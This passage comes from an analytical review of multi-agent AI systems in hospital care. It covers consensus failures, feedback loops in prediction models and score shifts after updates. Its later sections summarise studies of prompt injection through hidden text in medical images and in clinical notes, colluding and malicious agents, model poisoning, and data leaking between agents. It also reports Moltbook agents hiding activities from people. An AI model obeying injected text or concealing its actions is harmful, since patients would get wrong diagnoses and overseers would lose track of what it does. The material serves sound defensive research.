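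The 5.11% for suppressed minorities is more important than it may sound, because a wrong majority can override a correct minority only when the panel gets the answer wrong, which happened in about 27% of runs. If the audited cases are typical, a minority of the agents had the correct view in roughly a fifth of the wrong answers but were overridden. A better final step could have corrected some of these answers.

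All the rates depend on the automated auditor. To test it, Zhu and colleagues selected 200 steps that it had flagged and 200 that it had cleared, and three clinical experts judged each one. The experts upheld 152 of the 200 flags, about three-quarters, and found a failure in six of the 200 cleared steps. These counts are more useful than the auditor's sensitivity and specificity, which were 0.965 and 0.808 when compared with the experts' majority opinion, because those figures apply to an artificial sample in which half the steps were flagged. The auditor could hardly have wrongly flagged 19% of sound steps in the full study, since it reported suppressed minorities in only 5% of cases.

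The auditor was less reliable on unsupported observations. Its published score for them, 0.743 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, implies that the experts upheld only 13 of its 20 flags and found two failures among the 20 steps it had cleared. The experts agreed with one another better than average on this type of failure, which casts doubt on Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that such judgements are ambiguous even for people. The auditor also judged panels running on its own model, Gemini 3 Flash. Those panels had the lowest rate of unsupported image observations, but an auditor that misread an image in the same way as the panel would not notice the error.

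The questions were also much simpler than hospital work. Each came with a fixed list of answers, and no agent had to order a test, wait for a result or look through a patient's history. Panels that did these things might correct more mistakes, because they would have new evidence, or they might fail in ways that the ten types do not cover.

### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

A doctor who sees several models agree will probably be more confident in the answer. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that confidence is justified when the models rely on the same evidence. The researchers gave 34 LLMs 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered once from the question alone and once with a report compiled by software from a curated radiology knowledge base.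 All the models received the same report, and they did not communicate with each other.

| | Question alone | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of models choosing the most popular answer (median) | 85% | 97% |
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Questions on which the most popular answer was right | 153 of 169 | 149 of 169 |

With the report, the models agreed more and were right more often on average, but the most popular answer was right on four fewer questions, which could be due to chance. The report mostly helped weaker models catch up. Ministral-8B, for example, improved from 54% to 76%, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 88% to 84%. A weak model's improvement doesn't help the vote if the majority already had the right answer. On 11 questions, the report increased agreement but the most popular answer was wrong.

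Agreement was still a useful signal. On the larger of the study's two question sets, when models had the report, the most popular answer typically had the support of 96% of them if it was right and 67% if it was wrong. Farajiamiri and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.87 between agreement and the share of models that were right, but this is less impressive than it looks because the two quantities are equal whenever the most popular answer is right.

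Models rarely agreed strongly on a wrong answer. On three questions with the report and one without it, at least 80% of the models chose the same answer while fewer than 40% were right. In the worst case, the report reduced the share of correct models by 79 percentage points, so an error in shared evidence can mislead many models that would otherwise have been right.

The length of an explanation was not a useful sign of its accuracy. With the report, the typical correct response was 660 tokens (short pieces of text) long and the typical incorrect one was 668. Without it, correct responses were longer by a negligible amount.

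Three radiologists, one of them still in training, also rated how much harm the wrong answers might cause. They classed 72% as moderate or high in severity, but their agreement was barely better than chance, so this figure means little. The 572 items they rated also appear to be the incorrect options listed in the questions, not the nearly 1,100 wrong answers the models gave with the report alone, so the ratings don't reflect which wrong answers the models chose most often.

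The models in this study answered separately. When agents see one another's answers, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports this effect on medical questions, where deferral means passing a case to a person. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and the second either judges the case independently or copies the first.

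| | Never copies | Copies half the time | Always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents agree | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| An agreed answer is right | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| First agent's errors that disagreement exposes | 80% | 40% | 0% |

The second agent is right 80% of the time in every column, so a hospital that tested only its accuracy would not discover that the agent had stopped working as a check on the first.

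Agents can also claim to agree without changing their assessment. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) therefore measures an agent's stated agreement separately from the answer it would give and the probabilities it assigns to the options. The paper also cites earlier work in which models abandoned correct answers after a debate partner challenged them with invalid arguments. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one model did better when each reviewed its own work alone than when they debated without guidance. Some of the benefit that people attribute to a panel may come from giving a model a second attempt.

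### A system with tiers

Some developers have responded by giving agents a stricter structure. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents TAO, a system modelled on the way a nurse refers a difficult case to a doctor, who may refer it to a specialist. One agent decides what expertise a case needs, and another assigns agents with that expertise to three tiers, with at most three in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

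In TAO, each agent reports a level of risk, its confidence, its reasons and whether the case should go to a higher tier. The case can move up if any agent in the tier, or the tier as a whole, requests it. Agents in the next tier can send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and decides. TAO cannot recruit new experts partway through, even if the agents find they need one.

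Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other methods on five safety benchmarks. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Single model, no examples | Best competing method | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench (1 to 5) | Refusing unethical medical requests | 4.42 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red teaming (%) | Responding properly to difficult medical prompts | 48.5 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
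| SafetyBench (%) | Knowledge of physical and mental health safety | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Medical Triage (%) | Following a given ethical principle when allocating care | 53.2 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench (%) | Resisting harmful requests that use images | 84.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

TAO came first on all five benchmarks in the table. The claim that it came first on four out of five matches the results with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, where a single agent reasoning step by step scored 4.90 on MedSafetyBench and TAO scored 4.88. Several of the leads in the table are smaller than the variation between runs, and the clearest lead is on Medical Triage. The paper describes lower MedSafetyBench scores as safer but treats higher scores as better in its results.

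In the same comparison, MedAgents, an ordinary panel and one of the six designs that Zhu and colleagues audited, did worse than the single model on four of the five benchmarks. So the structure of a panel seems to matter. But none of these benchmarks tests whether agents notice a misread scan or a wrong diagnosis. TAO's results suggest that it is better at following safety and ethical rules, which is a different ability from correcting another agent's clinical error.

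When Kim and colleagues removed parts of TAO, safety on MedSafetyBench fell most without the first tier and least without the third. Removing the first tier takes away three agents instead of one, and few cases reach the third tier, so this doesn't necessarily mean that first-tier agents are individually more valuable. The test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and MedSafetyBench was the one benchmark where TAO did not outperform an agent working alone.

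TAO was almost as safe with the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it as it was with the strongest model in every tier. The reverse order was less safe. This fits the financial-report experiment, in which an early check removed far more errors than a final one. It also suggests that a hospital should not save its best model for difficult cases, because a weak first tier may not recognise that a case is difficult.

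Kim and colleagues also showed TAO's work on 20 triage scenarios to six doctors. With the doctors' feedback, its accuracy rose from 40% to 60%, a difference of four scenarios. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agents based on the same model may make correlated errors, and the tiers do not remove that problem.

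### When does a second agent add information?

A second agent is most useful when it has evidence that the first one lacked. In Athni's emergency department, it would need to look at the X-ray itself, and ideally compare it with an earlier image, instead of relying on the detector's label. If the second agent must work from the same image, a different model or method is more likely to catch the error than another copy of the same model assigned a different role.

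The second agent should record its own finding before it sees the first agent's answer, as two radiologists do when they read a scan independently. The agents can then discuss the case, but the system should keep their original answers, because disagreement between those answers is a better guide to possible errors than the later consensus. In the radiology study, where models could not influence one another, a divided vote was a fairly good sign that the most popular answer was wrong.

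When agents disagree, the final agent needs a way to settle the fact in dispute. For the enlarged ventricles, that could mean measuring them on the scan instead of counting votes or comparing job titles. If no further check is possible, the output should include both findings and the reason for each, because a summary that gives only the majority's answer leaves out what the second agent added.

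## What happens when one algorithm changes the data another depends on?

Two programs can affect each other without exchanging messages. If one raises an alarm and a doctor treats the patient, the treatment changes the patient's test results and outcome, and so changes what is recorded. Another program may later read that record or be trained on thousands like it. Filtering, by contrast, changes the mix of patients that reach a downstream algorithm but doesn't change the patients themselves. Software updates can cause similar problems, because a new version of an upstream program may score the same patients differently.

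### A successful warning that counts as a mistake

A hypothetical model predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would go into shock under usual care. The model flags 170 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors then give all 170 an early treatment that nobody received before, and it prevents half of the 80 cases.

| | Before doctors act on alerts | After |
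|---|---|---|
| Alert, then shock | 80 | 40 |
| Alert, no shock | 90 | 130 |
| No alert, then shock | 20 | 20 |
| No alert, no shock | 810 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 90% | 86% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns. But anyone who compares its alerts with the records will count the 40 prevented cases as false alarms, so the model will look worse as the treatment gets better. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that doctors may lose trust in such a model and stop using it.

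*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated doctors acting on alerts from a published hospital model. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. An AUC below 0.5 here means that patients with high scores had fewer events than patients with low scores, because treatment had prevented most of the events the model predicted.

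To separate this apparent decay from real decay, Ansari and colleagues estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back. Let P(A) be the share of patients flagged, P(D|A) the share of flagged patients who have the event, and CE(M) the change in the overall event rate that the model caused. Then

corrected positive predictive value = P(D|A) − CE(M) / P(A)

In the septic shock example, the model lowered the overall rate from 10% to 6%, so CE(M) is −4%. The corrected value is 23.5% + (4% / 17%), or 47%, as before. A real hospital can't observe the 10% rate, so it has to work out CE(M) from the number of extra patients treated and the effect of the treatment. Here 17% of patients received the new treatment, which lowered their risk by 23.5 percentage points on average, so the overall rate fell by 17% of 23.5, or 4 points.

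Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. Without correction, the positive predictive value was off by about 65% once the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points.

The hard part is estimating the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, which can make a treatment look less effective in the records than it is. In the example, each percentage point of error in that estimate moves the corrected value by one point. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. A network that also passes the underlying risk score to other programs would violate that assumption.

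### When harm makes a model look better

Monitoring can also mislead in the opposite direction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predictions, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

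Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survived six months. Under the new policy, 70 and 30 survive. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because tumour growth rate now separates survivors from non-survivors more sharply.

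van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps everyone to some degree and the hospital reserves it for patients with good predictions, the AUC can't fall. Whether a change in AUC is good news then depends on the old policy and the new one.

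| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good predictions | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good predictions | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The septic shock model belongs in the last row. Its AUC, calculated from the alerts alone, falls from 0.85 to 0.76 while patients benefit.

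Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, also can't show whether a model helped or harmed patients. It would be poor in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which 30% survived, but it would also be poor for the septic shock model, which helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not improved treatment, because either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to outcomes.

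These results come from mathematics and computed examples, so they don't show how often hospitals deploy such models. Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so the table will rarely apply exactly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for checking a model that a hospital deployed without a proper trial. They are still persuasive on their main point, that a hospital needs to monitor whom it treats and how those patients fare, as well as whether the predictions came true.

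Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted survival is above 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Patients like this one go without ECMO and die, so when developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 0%.

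### Retraining on records that a model has changed

Retraining can also undo a successful model's benefit. In the septic shock example, 47% of flagged patients would have gone into shock without the new treatment, but in the later records only 24% did. A model retrained on those records would estimate the risk for similar patients at about 24%. If the hospital treats only patients whose risk is above 30%, it would stop treating them, and the 40 prevented cases would return. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes such a cycle for a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors receive its predictions each January, and developers train a replacement on that year's data each December.

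Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated these effects with the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston (*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, 2022). The final version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports losses in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a mortality model once after doctors have used it | 9% to 39% of specificity |
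| Developers build a mortality model after doctors have used a kidney injury model | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Doctors use the mortality and kidney injury models together | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Vaid and colleagues used data from real patients but simulated the effects of treatment. They assumed that doctors acted on between 5% and 75% of the model's correct warnings and prevented the event, and they changed the recorded outcomes to match. They also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared came to harm because staff paid them less attention. After each retraining, they reset the model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so any damage appeared mainly as extra false alarms.

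In the preprint, the largest loss was a 39% fall in specificity, from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 900 survivors, false alarms would rise from 504 to 657. Surprisingly, this happened at the lowest level of success, where doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths the model had predicted. The loss at that level averaged 20% over all the rounds of retraining, and specificity varied a lot between rounds, so chance may have contributed to the 39% loss.

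The assumed neglect may also have contributed. If 10% of patients would have died, the lowest level of treatment success removes four or five deaths per 1,000 patients from the records, and neglect adds about four. The added deaths are among patients who looked healthy, so a model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more patients like them. The size of the loss probably depends on both the assumed neglect and how well the treatment works, although Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damaged models even with little or no neglect.

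In the second scenario, the records included 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. In the simulation, preventing the injury also prevented the death, which overstates the number of deaths prevented, since some of these patients would have died of something else. When doctors prevented half of the injuries the model had predicted, 185 deaths disappeared from the training data. The new mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, but its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a developer who looked at the AUC alone might have missed the drop in specificity.

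The result for two models used together depends largely on how the simulation defined an invalid prediction. Once doctors acted on one model's prediction, the simulation counted the other model's earlier prediction for that patient as invalid, because treatment had changed the patient's condition. When doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, fewer than 1% of predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the mortality predictions did. Some of these predictions would still have been right in practice. Vaid and colleagues recommend running every relevant model again after each change in treatment, which costs money because it requires new measurements.

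### Evidence from a working intensive care unit

Nobody seems to have measured these losses in routine care, but one deployment has revealed parts of the loop. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every prediction of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, during 212 admissions to an intensive care unit in Bern. In the four hours after a circulatory alarm, 74% of patients had a lactate test, a blood test that helps to detect failing circulation, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. Doctors may have ordered the extra tests because of the alarm or because they had noticed the deterioration themselves, and Noori and colleagues don't claim to know which.

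BEACON also depends on those tests. Among records from patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, its average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to use a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Its score could therefore fall and reassure staff simply because nobody had tested the patient lately.

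These findings suggest that an alarm can lead to tests that keep a patient's scores high, while a patient without alarms may get fewer tests and lower scores. In a network, a separate program that reduced unnecessary blood tests could suppress BEACON's warnings even if BEACON itself had not changed. Testing before deployment had found only a minor effect of this kind because the developers had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing.

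### When an update upstream shifts the scores

An update can disturb a downstream program even if no patient's treatment changes. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that in breast screening, the share of women an AI would have recalled for more tests roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, although the AI itself had not changed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the upgrade had altered the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see. Setting a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software fixed the problem.

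Such differences are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography systems in the UK and found seven models of machine, each running two to seven software versions. There were 36 combinations of model and version, before counting differences in image processing and radiation dose. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 British screening sites without influencing care, its scores differed enough from the earlier data that it needed a new threshold.

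A better version of an AI can cause problems for whatever uses its scores. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, which scores each examination from 1 to 10, on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. The newer version had a higher AUC (0.928 compared with 0.908) and gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, compared with 642 for the older version.

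Suppose a downstream program sends every examination with a score of 10 to a second radiologist. After the update, 81 cancers would newly qualify and 35 would drop out. Of those 35, 24 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. Another 23 interval cancers rose to a score of 10, so the total with that score fell only from 90 to 89 out of 200. A hospital that checked only the totals would see almost no change in this group.

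The update would have different effects on a program that cleared every examination with a score of 1. The number cleared would fall from 14,347 to 10,563, and the number of cancers among them from 14 to two. That is safer, but a department that had planned its staffing around the old version would have about 3,800 more examinations to read.

Changes in wording could be harder to correct, because text has no threshold to adjust. If an updated LLM started writing "no convincing fracture" instead of "no fracture", a downstream program that searched for the old phrase might treat the finding as missing. Both programs could pass their own tests, since a radiologist would accept either phrase.

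### What the remedies cost

The most basic remedy is to record when a model influenced care. MedLog, the logging system that Noori and colleagues used in Bern, stores the model's version, the person or program that called it, the inputs and outputs and, where possible, what happened to the patient. It can link the steps of a case that passes through several agents. The logs can be large, and one model that predicts missed appointments produced 2.9 million records in eight months at a New York health system. It is also often unclear whether a doctor acted because of a prediction, as with the lactate tests.

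With such a record, developers can exclude affected patients from the training data or add a marker showing that doctors acted on a prediction. Neither method fully restored performance in Vaid and colleagues' simulation. Excluding patients removes many of those with the disease, and models given the marker came to rely on it too heavily. Without a record, developers may have to exclude every patient who had an alert. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports the published study's recommendation that developers simulate each updating strategy at each hospital before using it.

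A hospital can't solve this problem by evaluating the model only on patients whom doctors left untreated. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that these patients are usually not a random sample. If the hospital treats everyone above a threshold, there are no untreated high-risk patients to study, and statistical reweighting can't correct for their absence.

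A holdout group solves this by withholding the model's output for some patients at random. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires recent data on care without the model. However, patients in the group miss the model's benefit. In the septic shock example, holding out 50 of every 1,000 patients (5%) would mean about two preventable cases of shock. The hospital would also learn slowly, because those 50 patients would include only about five cases. An estimated sensitivity of 80% would then have a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 100 cases.

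Researchers can instead run a trial in which they assign the model to some wards or hospitals at random and compare patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both regard this as the best test of whether using a model helps. But a trial can take years, and the model or the treatment may be out of date by then. Not every model needs such effort. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a way to detect, before developers train a model, whether its predictions are likely to change the outcomes.

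A hospital can lock the version of each program and refuse automatic updates. This keeps the scores stable but gives up improvements, such as the 47 additional screen-detected cancers that received Transpara's top score. The lock also has to cover the scanners, since the recall rate in de Vries and colleagues' study tripled without any change to the AI. Even a locked model becomes less accurate as patients and treatments change.

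A hospital that does update can keep a log of versions and compare the scores before and after. The product in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* writes its version number into every report, which makes such comparisons easy. Comparing scores would reveal a tripled recall rate but not the interval cancers in Norway that gained or lost the top score. To find those, the hospital would have to run both versions on the same stored examinations, pass each set of scores through the downstream programs, and have a radiologist review every case in which the final action changed. Each update would require extra computing and radiologists' time. Even then, the radiologist might agree with the new version's lower score for a cancer that nobody can yet see. Of the 24 interval cancers that lost the top score, two radiologists had originally read 20 as normal.

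## How could an attack or a data leak spread from agent to agent?

An attacker can use the same hand-offs through which accidental errors spread. Breaking into an ordinary hospital system usually takes a stolen password or a software flaw, but an attacker may be able to compromise an LLM-based agent just by getting it to read the right text. If that text changes the agent's output, the next agent receives the altered output from a source the hospital has set it up to trust.

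Permissions also add up across a network. Athni borrows the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read untrusted material and send data out. A network can have all three abilities even if the hospital gives no single agent all of them. For example, one agent might read referral letters and question a second, which searches patient records and passes its answers to a third, which sends emails.

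### How an attack gets in

In prompt injection, an attacker adds text to a model's input to change what the model does. The text may be an instruction, but Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, also count text that merely persuades, such as a false note citing an expert consensus. An LLM processes its instructions and its data as a single stream of text, so it can't reliably tell them apart.

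Injected text could reach a hospital in a referral letter, on a web page that an agent consults, or inside an image file from an outside clinic. It could then cause a wrong diagnosis or make an agent send out a patient's record. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

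Data poisoning targets what a model learns or remembers. An attacker might plant false cases in training data, and the damage would affect every patient the model is used for. Agents that save notes for later are also at risk. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites research in which attackers corrupted an agent's memory without direct access to it. In a hospital, an agent might save a false statement from one letter and use it months later.

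Poisoning can be hard to notice. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers altered 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it give incorrect biomedical facts while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks. They changed the model directly rather than its training data, but the result suggests that a hospital could test a corrupted model on standard medical questions and find nothing wrong.

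Patient data can leak without an attacker. An agent may put too much of a patient's record in a message to another agent or in a memory that other agents read.

### Hidden instructions in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether text hidden in an image could make a model overlook cancer. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and included CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs of skin. The researchers instructed the models to report that the organ looked healthy. They put some of these instructions in the accompanying text and others in the images, where they could make the writing tiny or so faint that a person would be unlikely to notice it.

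| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models were too inaccurate for clinical use even without an attack, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced theirs. Clusmann and colleagues also instructed a second copy of each model to supervise the first and look for malicious content in the image. The supervisor did not help Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Telling the models to behave ethically reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not help the other three.

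Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, ran a similar test on 100 clips of surgical and endoscopic video. When false text stayed on screen throughout a clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for o4-mini-high, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. The attacks reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy both on clips that showed bleeding (from 100% to 77%) and on clips that did not (from 90% to 67%), though there were only ten clips of each kind.

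All these models have newer versions, but a newer version is not necessarily harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro held up much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell to 22% in the same test. Claude 3.5 missed fewer cancers overall than Claude 3, but the attack raised its miss rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 35 for Claude 3.

Neither study connected the model to other programs. In a network, the model might convert the image into a label such as "no lesion" and pass on only the label. The label would not contain the hidden text, so software that scanned later messages for injected instructions would not detect the attack.

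### Does a panel of agents resist an injected note?

Single models are also vulnerable to written attacks. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Prompt injection succeeded in 94.4% of the conversations, and in 91.7% of those with the potential for extreme harm, such as recommending thalidomide in pregnancy.

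A panel might do better, since its agents can question one another. Sakib and colleagues tested this with MDAgents and MedAgents, two of the panel designs that Zhu and colleagues had checked for false consensus. Sakib's team added one misleading passage, in eight versions, to each of 591 medical licensing questions and counted how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's wrong one.

With Qwen3.8-27B, the attack succeeded 28.7% of the time against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With the older Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). In one case about a newborn exposed to HIV, a false note changed the panel's recommendation from preventive medication to reassurance.

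The panels failed because every agent read the same corrupted record. In MDAgents teams running on Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds of cases with one. A panel whose members read different documents might resist the attack better, but Sakib and colleagues did not test one.

The attacker may instead control some of the agents. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) had four assistant agents recommend the same wrong drug to an "AI doctor". Over 50 questions, the doctor's prescription was wrong 98% to 100% of the time. When another agent checked prescriptions against clinical guidelines, the error rate fell to zero.

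Both results are less impressive than they look. The checking agent used the same guidelines that defined the correct answers, so it could hardly fail. Any difference from the expected dose counted as a successful attack. In a preliminary test with only two colluding assistants, the attack was counted as successful against a doctor that reasoned independently but not against one told to follow the majority. Some of the independent doctor's errors were therefore probably ordinary dosing mistakes.

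### One bad agent in four layouts

The damage that one malicious agent can do also depends on who receives its messages. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) built teams of five GPT-4o agents in four layouts and gave them harmful medical requests, such as ones that would lead to medication misuse or fraud. They then replaced one agent with a malicious one that invented citations and evidence and pretended that other professionals agreed with it. Another LLM scored the teams' responses against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

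| Layout | How messages travel | Fall in score, one round | Largest fall over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Agents exchange messages without a leader | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |
| Centralised | Agents report to a leader, who decides | 3.6% | 18.7% |
| Layers | Each layer passes its work to the next | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Shared pool | Every agent reads and writes in one common space | 9.6% | 9.7% |

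Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the shared pool is the most vulnerable layout holds for a single round, but by the third round the centralised team had lost about twice as much as the team with the shared pool. A hospital that lets agents discuss a case for longer may therefore need to worry more about its orchestrator than about a shared record.

The layouts were not scored in quite the same way. For the shared pool and the decentralised team, the score covered the whole discussion, including what the malicious agent wrote, but for the other two it covered only the final summary or decision. GPT-4o is also out of date. Finally, the score measures ethics, not diagnosis, so a team that refused every unethical request could still accept a false scan result from a compromised agent.

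### Patient data in messages that nobody checks

Checking what leaves a system, as hospitals often do to protect privacy, is not enough for a network of agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 invented scenarios, 250 of them in healthcare. It counted a leak whenever a message, a shared memory or the final output contained information that the task did not require. An agent that books appointments, for example, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

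When two agents worked together, their messages to each other leaked data in 68.8% of runs, and their final outputs did so in 27.2%. When one agent worked alone, final outputs leaked data in 43.2% of runs. A hospital that checked only final outputs would therefore conclude that the network was safer and miss the leaks between agents. In healthcare, 62.4% of runs had a clean final output and a leak inside the system. Leaks between agents were about as common without an attacker as with one, which suggests that they mostly result from how agents normally delegate work.

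This definition of a leak is strict, since it includes two agents in one hospital sharing an unnecessary diagnosis. That doesn't expose the diagnosis to the public, but an attacker who compromised either agent, or read its stored messages, could get it. The models are also old, and messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 96.2% with Mistral Large.

With more agents in a network, a leak can spread further. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 of these scenarios, 100 of them in healthcare, in larger networks. The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere stayed at 61% to 63%, but the share in which protected data reached an agent outside the original pair varied with the network's structure. It was 34% to 39% when seven agents worked in a star around one coordinator, 43% to 48% when all agents could message one another, and 50% to 52%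 in a hierarchy of seven.

The experiment treated all the added agents as unauthorised, though in a real hospital some of them might have a good reason to see the data. Still, the results suggest that limiting the effect of a malicious agent can conflict with protecting private data. In Chen and colleagues' study, a team without a leader was the least affected by a malicious agent, but in this experiment networks without a coordinator spread private data more than the star network did.

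When one agent asked another to confirm a detail, the reply disclosed protected information in 26% of turns, compared with less than 3% for any other kind of exchange. Hospital staff constantly confirm names and dates of birth, and agents that copied this habit could spread that data each time.

### The argument from Moltbook

Athni worries about hospital networks partly because of what happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there repeated one another's misleading statements, hid some of their activities from people and appeared to form hierarchies with leaders and followers. Athni reasons that one malicious message in a hospital could influence every agent downstream, that a compromised agent could extract patient data by questioning other agents, and that a triage agent might begin to override diagnostic agents.

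People steered much of the behaviour, which weakens this argument. Athni acknowledges critics' view that human prompting, attempts to attract attention and tainted training data drove many of the most sensational discussions, and that human tampering may have produced the hierarchies. If a person tells an agent to act like a king, its posts do not show that agents develop hierarchies by themselves. Moltbook's agents also had no shared task, whereas a hospital chooses which programs to connect and what each may do.

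This objection does less to weaken the point about security, because an attacker is also a person steering an agent. But the experiments on injected notes and malicious agents support that point more directly than Moltbook does, even though none of them took place in a working hospital.

### Agents that the hospital did not approve

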